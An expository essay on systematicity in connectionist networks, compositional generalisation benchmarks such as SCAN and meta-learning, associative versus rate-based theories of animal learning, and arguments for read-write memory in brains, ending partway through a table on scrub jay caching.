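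The second network may also have taken the sentences apart. Its training didn't require it to recover the names and the verb, but its 13 hidden units could have separated them before producing the answer, and the success rate doesn't rule this out. Aydede suggests instead that training the compressing network puts codes for sentences of the same form into the same region of the space of possible codes, and that the second network learns to treat everything in that region alike.

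### Who is right about what?

Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the parts of a tensor product need not be present as separate items, but whether they are depends on the choice of role vectors. With (1, 0) for the chaser and (0, 1) for the chased, the grid for "cats chase dogs" is [1 0; 0 1]. Its columns are the vectors for cats and dogs, stored side by side as if in two registers. Multiplying this grid by a fixed matrix turns it into the mixed grid [1 1; 1 −1], and another matrix turns it back. Smolensky notes that if all the units are linear, networks using the two codes will behave the same way, although damage will affect them differently and they may not learn the same things. So it would be very odd if the word "cats" could affect what happens in one of these networks but not in the other.

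The miracle therefore has an ordinary explanation, which is that the word has its effect through the whole pattern instead of through a few units of its own. If "dogs" replaces "cats" as the chaser, all four numbers in the mixed grid change, and a network that extracts the chaser gets "dogs". Chalmers's network suggests that words can also have their effect this way in a learned code, at least in a very small language.

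Guarini and Aydede disagree about whether such a network is an alternative to a classical system. Guarini says that it is, because classical symbols must physically contain their parts. Aydede says that it isn't. He thinks the arguments for a language of thought require structured representations and processes that respond to the structure, however the structure is physically realised. He compares tensor products to Gödel numbers, which mathematicians use to code formulas as whole numbers. If a, R and b are coded as 1, 2 and 3, then aRb is 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250 and bRa is 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The digits of 2,250 don't include 3, the code for b, but factorising the number shows that b comes last.

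Aydede is more convincing about the cases in which Smolensky's method works perfectly. When the roles are independent and a fixed matrix extracts the left branch of any tree, the symbolic description of that step is exact, and calling the network non-classical seems to describe only its wiring. Smolensky has a stronger claim to an alternative to the classical account when the units are nonlinear and no set of symbolic rules predicts exactly what the network will do. How far real networks are like this is an empirical question. It applies to trained networks as well as those built by hand, because McCoy and colleagues found that tensor products closely approximate the codes in a range of trained networks.

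This leaves the objection that a connectionist could just as easily wire a network to tie aRb to zSq. Guarini replies that the objection doesn't apply to tensor products. If a network has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the roles, and can multiply and add them, it can represent Jill loving Jack as easily as Jack loving Jill. Chalmers adds that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thinks what matters is whether a system of the right kind would develop under any normal conditions. He admits that connectionists had not shown this. They had networks with the right property, but no account of how a developing mind would acquire it.

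## Do trained networks generalise rules as people do?

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on thought experiments about which sentences a person could understand. Researchers have since turned these into experiments on networks. They train a network on part of a small language, leaving out some combinations of words, and then test it on those combinations.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test of this kind called SCAN. Its 13 English words combine into 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a command one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in its activations.

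After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% was enough to get about 93% right. Lake and Baroni then left every longer command containing "jump" out of the training set. They trained the networks on "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction. A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns the word "jump" can also understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the omitted commands right.

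In the same experiment with "turn left", the networks got about 90% right. They had practised the action of turning left in many other commands, such as "walk left", but had practised jumping only in response to the single word "jump". Adding longer "jump" commands to the training set helped gradually. With 8 of them, a network got 38% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed these extra examples. One network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

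Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions also did poorly when the answer was longer, getting at most 20.8% right, even though all the words had appeared in training.

### Training a network on 100,000 languages

Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it were trained on many languages that worked in similar ways. They tried this form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In ordinary training the language stays the same, so the weights can store what its words mean. They changed the language with every exercise, so the network had to work out the meanings from examples in its input.

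The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Each of its 100,000 training exercises had its own randomly generated grammar, with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. The input contained a set of worked examples followed by a query. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a language whose combination of rules they had kept out of the training set. Some of the examples in that language look like this:

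| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

Fep repeats a colour three times, blicket puts one colour on both sides of another, and kiki swaps the phrases on either side of it. Other examples show that kiki applies last. In the examples, zup appears only on its own, as "jump" did in SCAN. In the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the first phrase, "dax blicket zup", gives red yellow red, and the second, "zup fep", gives yellow yellow yellow. Kiki puts the second phrase first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

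Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples and 10 queries in this language. The participants got 80.7% of the answers exactly right, without having practised on thousands of similar languages. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they gave one disc for each word, as if fep were another colour word. The network was right 82.4% of the time when the experimenters sampled from its possible answers. When they took its most probable answer instead, the best training run got every query right.

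The similar scores are weaker evidence than they look because Lake and Baroni included human kinds of mistakes in the network's training, at roughly the human rate. A score near 80% therefore shows that the network can imitate people's mistakes as well as their successes, but not that it would make those mistakes without such training. The perfect score is better evidence that it could apply the rules.

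Meta-learning also nearly removed the problem with "jump", cutting the error rate on that part of SCAN from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. But it still failed on all of SCAN's longer sequences, and on every item with a more complex sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network could handle a new language only if it resembled the languages in its training. Even the new words it was given were old ones with new meanings, because its vocabulary was fixed at eight words and six colours.

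### Where the 2023 network breaks down

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the test language and examples but replaced the original queries with 100 random ones. They tried each query with every pairing of words and colours, since it shouldn't matter whether the word for yellow is zup or dax. The network answered 51 queries correctly with every pairing, 24 with only some pairings, and 25 with none.

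One of the queries the network got only partly right has the form of the worked example, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". Lake and Baroni had tested a similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network got right. But the answer to that query is six yellow discs, so the network would have been correct even if it had put the parts in the wrong order. With dax as the first word, the order matters, and the network was right in 46% of the 4,320 pairings. This rises to 70% if a second reading of the query, which the examples don't quite rule out, is also counted as correct.

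The network was right 62% of the time when the held-out word, zup, meant green, but only 16% when it meant yellow. Brenden Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the overall score to 64%, but the score for yellow was still only 41%, compared with 76% for red. A learner that was using the rules shouldn't have needed the shuffling.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of fep. In training, every operation had produced two to eight discs. The network could learn a fep that repeated a colour any number of times in that range, though it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn a fep that repeated the colour once or nine times. It failed even when the query was one of the worked examples and it only had to copy the answer.

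The nine-disc failure is easier to excuse than the one-disc failure, because the network had never had to produce a ninth disc but had practised giving a single disc as the answer to every colour word. It couldn't treat "repeat once" as an operation. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it also couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised three and five. Lake and Baroni had reported some success with operations missing from training, so the network can handle some new ones, but it evidently hadn't learned the general idea of repeating something n times.

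Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni set aside for checking the network, 179 used a combination of operations that had already appeared in training under other names. This weakens the claim that the network can discover unfamiliar rules. It matters less for systematicity, since "jump twice" requires using a familiar operation on a new word.

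They also found languages in which the network did badly. In the worst, it got only 41% of the answers right. The word for "twice" appeared in only one example in that language, which also contained the word for "thrice", and the network often treated the two words as synonyms. The low score may be partly due to their choice of network, which seems to have been the version trained to make human-like mistakes. They think a more basic problem is that the network has to answer in one go, without checking its guesses about words against the examples.

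Lake and Baroni don't appear to have published a reply. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) sets out Lake's general position. It accepts that networks are still less compositional than people but says the gap is "smaller than ever before". It also says that people apply rules imperfectly, and that networks should have to meet the same standard. This is reasonable, but nobody has tried Goodale and Mascarenhas's 100 queries on people. They strongly suspect that people would not show the same pattern of failures. It would be surprising if people who understood the language did four times as well with green as with yellow.

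### Larger models and harder tests

According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this is a poor guide to current models, and results from 2025 are also out of date. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on shapes that changed, for example by rotating or moving, depending on their form, their colour and a neighbouring object. The models saw examples of each change alone and of each pair combined, then had to apply all three at once. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored below 3%, while a small network trained by Lake and Baroni's method scored 78%. A larger language model specialised for grid puzzles went from under 1% to 78% after further training on the examples in the test, so it evidently had the capacity for the task but needed the extra training to use it.

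The best evidence on current models comes from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences and then translate new ones. For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), members of the official jury marked models' answers to that year's unseen problems by the criteria they use for human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal. Some models may have already known something about the languages, but this didn't help them significantly. These problems are far more varied than Lake and Baroni's, so frontier models can infer rules from examples and apply them to new cases.

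ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something similar in games whose rules the player has to discover. Once a frontier model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally needs about as many moves as a person does. The comparison covers only levels that GPT-6 Astra completed, so it measures how well the model uses rules it has found, but not how often it finds them.

Neither result shows that the models would pass a test like Goodale and Mascarenhas's, in which the rules stay the same and only irrelevant details change. A model can win a gold medal and still make occasional mistakes when such details change. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tried to separate knowledge of a rule from knowledge of similar words. They taught people and models an invented verb in active sentences such as "The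 ___ has always blorked the ___", then tested them on passive ones. In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a pattern that fits no known English verb. People placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but every model did worse on the passives. When the sentences instead described people blorking drinks, so that the verb could mean something like "sip", BERT and Llama 3.2 1B no longer did worse on the passives, though GPT-2 and some others still did.

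These models seem to have relied on the new verb's resemblance to verbs they knew, whereas people could use the grammatical pattern alone. However, Wilson and Frank didn't test any frontier models, and the largest model they tested had only 2.8 billion parameters. They also taught the verb by changing the models' weights, but a new word would normally appear in a frontier model's input. The result is strong evidence that a model can produce fluent English without having this rule in a general form, but we can't infer much from it about what the best models can do.

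*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) uses a harder test than SCAN and suggests that SCAN leaves out much of the difficulty of combining rules. A SCAN command spells out what to do, whereas Qi and colleagues gave small transformers two grids of digits and asked for a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn one grid into the other. The best network solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems, but only 55.3% of problems designed so that the moves interfered with or concealed one another. It solved 15.8% of the hardest group, although some of those problems needed more moves than any in training. When the researchers limited the interference, or supplied all but the last move, the scores returned to about the ordinary level. The networks could apply each move, so they lacked a way to search for the right series. This is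 a real limitation, but people can have it too, since someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly can still miss a checkmate.

### Does systematic behaviour have the same cause in networks and people?

There is now good evidence that networks can behave systematically, at least on rules like those they have practised and, for frontier models, on a wider range of problems, but it doesn't settle why they do. A network could behave systematically for a different reason than people do. Even if the reason were the same, the network's architecture might not guarantee systematic behaviour.

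To compare their network with people, Lake and Baroni also built a symbolic model that knew the rules of the test language and sometimes made the mistakes people make. It predicted people's answers to the ten queries about as well as the network did. The network was better at predicting what people would guess when they had no examples to learn from, but it had been trained on other people's guesses. Behaviour of this kind can't show whether people use symbols and sometimes make mistakes, or use something more like the network. Making small, irrelevant changes to the task is more informative, because it can distinguish a rule from a collection of habits that usually gives the same answer. Experiments on a network's internal workings can test the difference more directly.

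The SCAN results show that architecture isn't enough to make a network systematic. The same kind of transformer got almost every "jump" command wrong after ordinary training and almost every one right after meta-learning. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the network's systematicity came from its training data and was not built in. An architecture that can produce both systematic and unsystematic networks can't by itself explain why all minds are systematic.

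The explanation might lie in the training instead, but the results depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up that training. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made every length from two to eight equally common, the network struggled to generalise at all. Mondorf and colleagues' network fell from 87% to 69%, averaged over several versions of the test, when they stopped asking it to copy the worked examples as well as answer the queries. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to engineers choosing a network's wiring applies equally to experimenters choosing its training.

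Lake and Baroni accept that no child grows up solving thousands of grammar puzzles, but point out that children get years of practice at combining words. Language models offer some support for the idea that such practice can teach systematicity, since much of their ability comes from predicting ordinary text that nobody wrote for that purpose. However, the people who wrote the text could already combine words systematically, and the models need far more language than a child does. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person needs 10 to 100 million words and a large language model needs trillions, and they say that models trained on the human amount are much less impressive.

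## Why do Gallistel and King reject learning by association?

Lake and Baroni's networks, like nearly all artificial ones, learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Gallistel and King deny that animals learn this way, even for something as simple as learning that a tone means food. In *Learning and Memory*, Gallistel (2008) contrasts two views. In one, experience rewires the brain so that the animal behaves better in its surroundings. In the other, which Gallistel and King hold, the animal extracts facts from its experience and stores them for later use.

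The first view draws heavily on the work of Pavlov, whose dogs began to produce digestive juices when they heard someone preparing their food. No dog is born with a path from the ear to the digestive glands, so Pavlov assumed that repeated pairings of the sound and the food had built one.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how such a link grows, which became the most influential model of associative learning. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, sets it out in two equations. Each cue has an associative strength w, and the animal's prediction of reward is the total strength of the cues that are present:

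r̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Each strength then changes by

Δwᵢ = αxᵢ(r − r̂)

where r is 1 if a reward came and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. This is the same delta rule that can teach a network to add. With α = 0.5, four trials might go like this:

| Trial | What happens | Prediction | Error | Tone's new strength | Light's new strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
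| 1 | Tone, then food | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tone, then food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Tone and light, then food | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Tone, no food | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |

In trial 3 the light gains only 0.125, because the tone already predicts most of the food. The light would have gained 0.5 on its own. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and predicting it is one of the rule's best-known successes.

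### One number for many facts

After trial 2 the tone's strength is 0.75. A louder tone with a learning rate of 0.75 would have reached the same strength after one pairing, so nobody can tell from the strength how many pairings there were. In real animals, Gallistel notes, the apparent strength of an association also depends on the delay before the food, the tastiness of the food and the time between pairings. All of these are combined in one number, and nobody can work out any of them from it. Gallistel concludes that the strength isn't a symbol, since it must be possible to work out at least one aspect of the past from a symbol.

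A measure can lose information and still represent a definite fact about the world. A rate of one reward a minute does so, even though it doesn't show whether the animal had five rewards in five minutes or fifty in fifty. The problem with associative strength is that it mixes unrelated facts. This is a good argument against storing them all in a single link, but a network has many links and might use several of them to keep the facts separate.

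Gallistel's second objection applies however many links there are. A neuron receives the product of a connection's strength and the signal that arrives on it. If the product is 6, the strength could be 2 and the signal 3, or the other way round, so the neuron can't recover the strength from the product alone. A circuit could solve this by sending a standard test signal, but it would then be reading the synapse as a memory cell, a role that associationists don't usually give it.

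Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, also argues that associations are not facts. A prominent neuroscientist had offered him a counterexample, the link between two celebrities, JA and BP, which researchers had detected in a patient's brain. Suppose someone who has never heard of either learns only that they are associated. For all this person knows, JA could be a town near BP, a solvent for BP or BP's mother. But if they learn that JA is BP's former wife, they can infer that JA is a person and that the two were once married.

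The example works against bare links, but not against a network that also represents the relation, for instance with a tensor product that binds JA to the role of former wife. *Cellular computation and cognition* (Fitch, 2023) mentions a general reply of this kind, that associations at a lower level may encode symbols at a higher one. Gallistel could accept this, because such a network would implement the symbols that he says the brain needs.

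### What pigeons and rats learn about time

Animals learn when a reward will come as well as what signals it. In *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*, Gibbon (1977) treats them as estimating the time to the next reward, with errors that grow in proportion to the interval. If an animal's guesses about a 10-second wait are typically off by 2 seconds, its guesses about a 20-second wait will typically be off by 4 seconds. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel (2010) say in *Time and Associative Learning* that animals learn such intervals even when they do nothing in anticipation of the reward.

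Timing also affects how quickly they learn. In the 1970s John Gibbon and his colleagues lit up a key before giving pigeons food, and counted the trials it took until a bird pecked at the key on three trials out of four. In 41 groups of birds, the light came on between 1 and 64 seconds before the food, and the gap between trials lasted between 6 and 768 seconds. A longer delay slowed learning and a longer gap sped it up, but multiplying both by the same amount made no difference. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping*, summarise results from 12 laboratories with the formula

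n ≈ 300 ÷ (I/T)

where n is the number of rewards needed, I is the gap and T is the delay from cue to reward. A 4-second delay with a 48-second gap requires about 25 rewards, and so does an 8-second delay with a 96-second gap.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this. To apply it, Gershman divides time into short steps and treats the experimental chamber as a cue that is always present. If food comes at the end of a 10-second tone and each step lasts a second, the prediction during the tone settles at 0.1, however long the gap is. In simulation, doubling the gap also had almost no effect on the learning curve.

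The evidence from rodents was less clear than the evidence from pigeons, so Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups of rats with different delays and gaps. The ratio C/T, where C is the whole time from one reward to the next, ranged from 1.5 to 300. The higher the ratio, the fewer trials the rats needed, and neither C nor T had any further effect once the ratio was taken into account. The four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than the pigeon formula predicts. Harris and Gallistel suggest that this was because these rats were slow to find their first pellets. In another experiment, untrained rats took a median of 39 seconds to do so, which would reduce a ratio of 300 to 80.

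Some earlier studies of rats had found no effect of the ratio. Harris and Gallistel think these studies confused the point at which responding begins with its eventual strength, which depended on T alone in their own rats. Applying one earlier study's method to their data also showed no significant effect, which gives this explanation some support. A result in Austen and Sanderson's *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition* (2020) is harder to explain away. They gave mice one cue that averaged 10 seconds and another that averaged 40. The shorter cue should have produced faster learning, but it changed only how much the mice responded.

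Omitting some rewards also tests the associative account. In the table, one omitted reward undid half of the tone's strength, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that an animal fed after only some of the cues will need more rewards to learn. Kakade and Dayan report that pigeons need about the same number of rewards, so if food follows half the cues, they need about twice as many cues. Researchers also disagree about this evidence. Gottlieb (2004), in *Acquisition with partial and continuous reinforcement in pigeon autoshaping*, concluded that his results generally favoured associative theories, while Harris and Gallistel cite the same paper as evidence for their own theory.

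Gallistel has also argued that animals start responding abruptly, as if they had reached a decision. The smooth learning curve may come from averaging across animals. If four animals jump from no response to a full response on trials 10, 20, 30 and 40, their average climbs gradually although none of them did. *Slow or sudden* (2022), a review of such curves, confirms that group averages can hide rapid learning in individuals. But abruptness is weak evidence against associations, because a link that strengthens gradually would also produce a sudden response if the animal responded only when the link's strength passed some threshold.

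Gallistel has since softened this claim. Once the rats in the 2026 experiment had begun to respond, a steady rise to the peak fitted their responding better than a sudden step. The evidence strongly favored the steady rise in 69% of rats and the step in none. The steady rise also fitted better than the curve that the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts, in which the largest gains come first. Harris and Gallistel now say only that the first increase can be large.

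### Estimating rates instead of strengthening links

In 2000 Gallistel and Gibbon proposed that animals store durations, count rewards and divide the counts by the durations to get rates. In their model, an animal starts responding to a cue when the rate of reward during the cue is high enough compared with the rate without it.

Suppose a light comes on 4 seconds before food, with 20-second gaps between trials. The rate during the light is one reward per 4 seconds. No food has come in the gaps, but the animal can conclude only that the background rate is probably no more than one reward in all the time it has waited there. After one trial it has waited 20 seconds, so the rate during the light is 5 times this upper limit. After 60 trials it has waited 1,200 seconds, and the rate during the light is 300 times the limit. If 300 is the threshold, the animal starts responding after 60 trials,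 as the pigeon formula predicts. Skipping half the rewards doubles both the light time and the gap time per reward, so the ratio after a given number of rewards stays the same.

Rates can also be added and subtracted, which helps an animal decide what to credit for a reward. If food comes once a minute in the chamber with the light off and four times a minute with it on, the light accounts for three of the four. This explains why animals respond less to a cue when they also get free food between its appearances, even though food follows the cue as often as before.

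The theory also covers cues that never come with food. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), Balsam, Simpson and colleagues gave rats food only when a tone was off. The tones lasted 80 seconds. Rats learned the difference after fewer pellets when the gaps between tones lasted 20 seconds than when they lasted 80, although the longer gaps contained more food. With 20-second gaps, the end of a tone raised the expected rate of food to five times the overall average, compared with twice the average with 80-second gaps. The rats evidently learned from this contrast. A theory based on pairing the tone with food has difficulty explaining why rats that got more food in each gap needed more pellets to learn.

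### Associative and Bayesian replies

Kakade and Dayan accept that animals estimate rates but think the threshold of 300 is absurd. With a 4-second light and a 20-second gap, food that came at random would come during the light one time in six. Learning that the light matters is like noticing that a die always lands on 1. A gambler would be sure after five or six throws, but the pigeons take 60. Kakade and Dayan also cite an experiment in which food came every 8 seconds during the light and every 75 seconds without it. The rate was only about nine times higher during the light, so a bird with a threshold of 300 would never have responded, but the pigeons responded after about 30 rewards.

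Their explanation is that experimenters usually feed the birds in the chamber before training starts. In their Bayesian model, the chamber and the light each predict the rate of reward, and the animal gives more weight to whichever has proved more reliable. At first, only the chamber has a record of success, so the light's prediction has little influence. This explains why pigeons learn much faster if they first spend time in the chamber without food. The model keeps most of Gallistel's view of what animals learn but replaces his account of how they decide.

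As a compromise, Gershman shows that an animal could estimate rates with a rule very close to Rescorla and Wagner's, provided that the learning rate falls as the animal gains experience. The important change is that the animal decides whether to respond by comparing the rate during the cue with the background rate. This version also reproduces the effect of the ratio. A connection strength could then represent a rate, which weakens the claim that no connection strength can represent a fact. But the animal would still need some record of how long it had been learning in order to set the learning rate.

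Temporal-difference learning deals with time in another way. It updates the prediction from moment to moment, using the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the reward expected from that moment on and γ, which is at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Many neuroscientists think that the brain chemical dopamine signals this error. In one version, a tone sets off a series of internal signals that peak one after another, each with its own adjustable weight. If food comes after 10 seconds, the signals active at about that time gain weight, and the next tone produces an expectation that rises at the right moment. The network has learned the interval without storing the number 10 anywhere. The timing of responses is therefore not enough to refute associations. Gallistel's side has better evidence in experiments that Balsam, Simpson and colleagues cite, in which animals transferred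 what they knew about an interval to other cues and other responses.

Gallistel and his collaborators also object that such models divide time into imaginary trials. If food can come at any moment during a tone, nobody can count the times it failed to come. A reviewer of *Information, certainty, and learning* thought this conclusion was overstated, because mathematicians routinely convert between a rate and a probability for a very short interval. The reviewer is right that existing models have this problem, but that it doesn't prove every model based on probability must fail.

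### Does a rarer reward teach more?

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested these theories on mice by changing only the gap between trials. They played a quarter-second tone shortly before giving each mouse a drop of sugar water, and recorded when the mouse began to lick in anticipation.

| Gap between trials | Average trials needed | Gap × trials |
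|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, the mice learned in about the same total time however many rewards they had. Removing nine rewards out of ten made the mice learn ten times as much from each remaining one. When rewards were an hour apart, learning per reward rose less than proportionally, as exact proportionality would have meant learning in 1.3 trials. The number of trials per day didn't explain the difference, because mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly.

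The results so far fit Gallistel's ratio, but the next one does not. Burke and colleagues kept the one-minute gap and rewarded only half the tones. Gallistel's account predicts that the mice would need as many rewards as before, because the time between rewards and the tone time per reward had both doubled. They needed 45 on average, about half as many as before. Two of the ten mice never began to lick and are not in the average, but their dopamine responses showed that they too had learned something about the tone. When only a tenth of the tones were rewarded, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice with ten-minute gaps.

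Temporal-difference learning did worse. The best version with a series of internal signals predicted that learning would take more total time when trials were widely spaced. It fitted much better when the researchers scaled its learning rate by the time between rewards, but nothing in the theory requires this. Standard versions also imply that dopamine should start to dip at missing rewards by the time it rises at the tone. In the mice, the rise appeared after about 25 missing rewards and the dip only after about 107.

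The results favour a model from the same laboratory, called ANCCR, which learns by looking backwards. At each reward it updates its estimate of how often the tone came first, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the tone leads to a reward:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) ÷ p(tone)

All the terms must cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each update has to count ten times as much. This predicts the results for intervals of up to ten minutes, including those with skipped rewards. However, Burke and colleagues kept the delay between tone and reward the same throughout these tests. Harris and Gallistel's rats needed more trials when that delay was longer relative to the time between rewards. A complete theory has to explain both results, as well as why skipping rewards lowered the number needed by mice but not by pigeons.

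Even a model that learns associations in this way needs a measure of how long ago the last reward came and which reward it was. When mice with ten-minute gaps also got two free drops of chocolate milk during each gap, they still learned about the sugar water in 12 trials, far fewer than they would have needed if every sweet drink had counted as the same reward. The measure could be a stored number, or a chemical trace that builds up after each reward of a given kind and keeps changing steadily for at least ten minutes.

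## Why would computing require a memory that can be written and read?

A chemical trace that built up after each reward would let a mouse judge how long ago the last one came, but only the process that it fed into could use it. Gallistel and King (2010), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, argue that animals need to store facts in a form that many different processes can use. They conclude that the brain must have a read-write memory with addresses. Their argument has five steps:

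1. Useful computations combine at least two values.
2. The values usually arrive at different times, so the earlier one has to last until the later one comes.
3. Nobody can foresee which values an animal will need to combine, so its brain can't have a separate circuit ready for each combination.
4. The brain must therefore keep values in a store and bring any of them to the same computing machinery.
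5. It can do this only if it can find them, so the store needs addresses.

The first step rests on the fact that a computer can build any function of many values from functions of two values, but not from functions of one. For example, it can add three numbers by adding two and then adding the third to the result. If it only strings together functions of one value, such as doubling or changing the sign, a second number never enters the calculation.

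When people learn a fact, they cannot predict which other facts they will need to combine it with. Gallistel gives the example of someone whose spouse asks them to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to collect the children. Their answer depends on how long the day's remaining tasks will take, what the traffic is like at that hour, how hard it is to park and what the preschool charges for lateness.

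### Look-up tables and procedures

One way to add is to store every answer in advance. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a look-up table for adding two such numbers needs 65,536 × 65,536 entries, or about 4.3 billion. The schoolbook procedure needs only 16 small adder circuits, one for each column.

| Bits in each number | Entries in the look-up table | Adder circuits |
|---|---|---|
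| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 16 |
| 32 | about 18 billion billion | 32 |

Gallistel and King say that building a lookup table of sums takes more information than anyone will ever get out of it. Adding binary numerals column by column takes little information, because the form of a binary numeral reflects its value. If a brain represented 7 with one neuron and 8 with an unrelated neuron, it would have no columns to add and would need a table.

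Only some neural networks do arithmetic by table. In one model of navigation that Gallistel criticises, each pair of variables has its own table, made of tens of thousands of neurons. But the unit in the first section that learned to add uses two weights and a bias instead of a table. The objection to tables therefore applies to a particular way of coding numbers, which a connectionist doesn't have to use. The adding unit still has the other problem, because both numbers must reach it at the same time.

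### Memory without a tape

A finite-state machine is the simplest kind of machine that remembers anything. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. It needs two states to track whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses, 1,001 states to count up to 1,000 pulses, and about a million to keep two such counts.

A Turing machine has a table of rules and a tape that it can write to and read from. According to Gallistel and King, neuroscientists who put all memory into modifiable connections are trying to do without the tape and make the table hold everything. Gallistel and King object that the table would have to allow for every experience an animal might have, while a tape needs room only for the experiences the animal does have.

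A finite-state machine would need 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸, to remember ten 16-bit numbers. Ten registers can hold the same numbers with 160 on-off switches. But those switches have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings between them, so a machine with ten registers is itself a finite-state machine, as is a laptop. A large enough finite-state machine could do anything a finite animal can do, so the argument for read-write memory can't show that animals do something no finite-state machine could.

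A machine that remembers ten numbers can have 10⁴⁸ possible states. If those states have no parts, the machine needs a separate row in its table for each one, and no one could build a table that large. If it stores each number in its own register, it can change one without touching the other nine and use one adding circuit for all of them. This is much like having a rule for forming sentences instead of a list of them. However, a network's states also have parts, the activations of its units, and the weights determine how each activation changes. Gallistel and King's objection therefore applies only to networks that can't change or retrieve one remembered value separately from the rest.

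### Indirect addressing

Pointers, which are stored addresses, let a machine use the same procedure on values it has never met before. Suppose a jay's memory had numbered cells, with these records of two hiding places:

| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 100 | 200 |
| 101 | 210 |
| 200, 201, 202 | worms, under the oak, day 3 |
| 210, 211, 212 | peanuts, by the fence, day 5 |

To find the first cache's age, the machine fetches 200 from cell 100, adds 2, fetches "day 3" from cell 202 and subtracts it from today's date. If it starts from cell 101 instead, the same steps give the age of the peanuts. Computer scientists call using a stored address to find another cell indirect addressing. It separates a variable from its value, because cell 100 can stand for "the current cache" whatever record it points to. It also lets the machine do arithmetic on addresses, such as adding 2 to 200.

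Gallistel says that western scrub jays make more than 30,000 caches. If a jay can set a course from any cache to any other, it has about 900 million possible journeys. (Gallistel's figure of about 10 billion is too high.) The bird can't have a separate circuit for each journey, but it could manage with one circuit that subtracts any stored position from any other.

Cells use indirect addressing to control their genes. A stretch of DNA called a promoter acts as a gene's address, and a protein that binds to it switches the gene on. Some genes code for proteins that bind to the promoters of other genes, which is how a single gene can start the development of a whole eye. So evolution can produce indirect addressing, although cells inherit the information in their genes rather than writing it there from experience.

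### What jays remember about their food

Scrub jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether the birds take this into account. *Time in mind* explains that the birds had grown up in captivity, so the experimenters could control what they knew about worms. One group learned that worms go bad, while the other only ever found fresh ones. The birds hid both foods and searched for them either 4 or 124 hours later. The delays differed by exactly five days, so both searches took place at the same time of day. The experimenters removed all the food before the search so that the birds couldn't smell it.

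| What the birds had learned | Searched for after 4 hours | Searched for after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Worms go bad | Worms | Peanuts |
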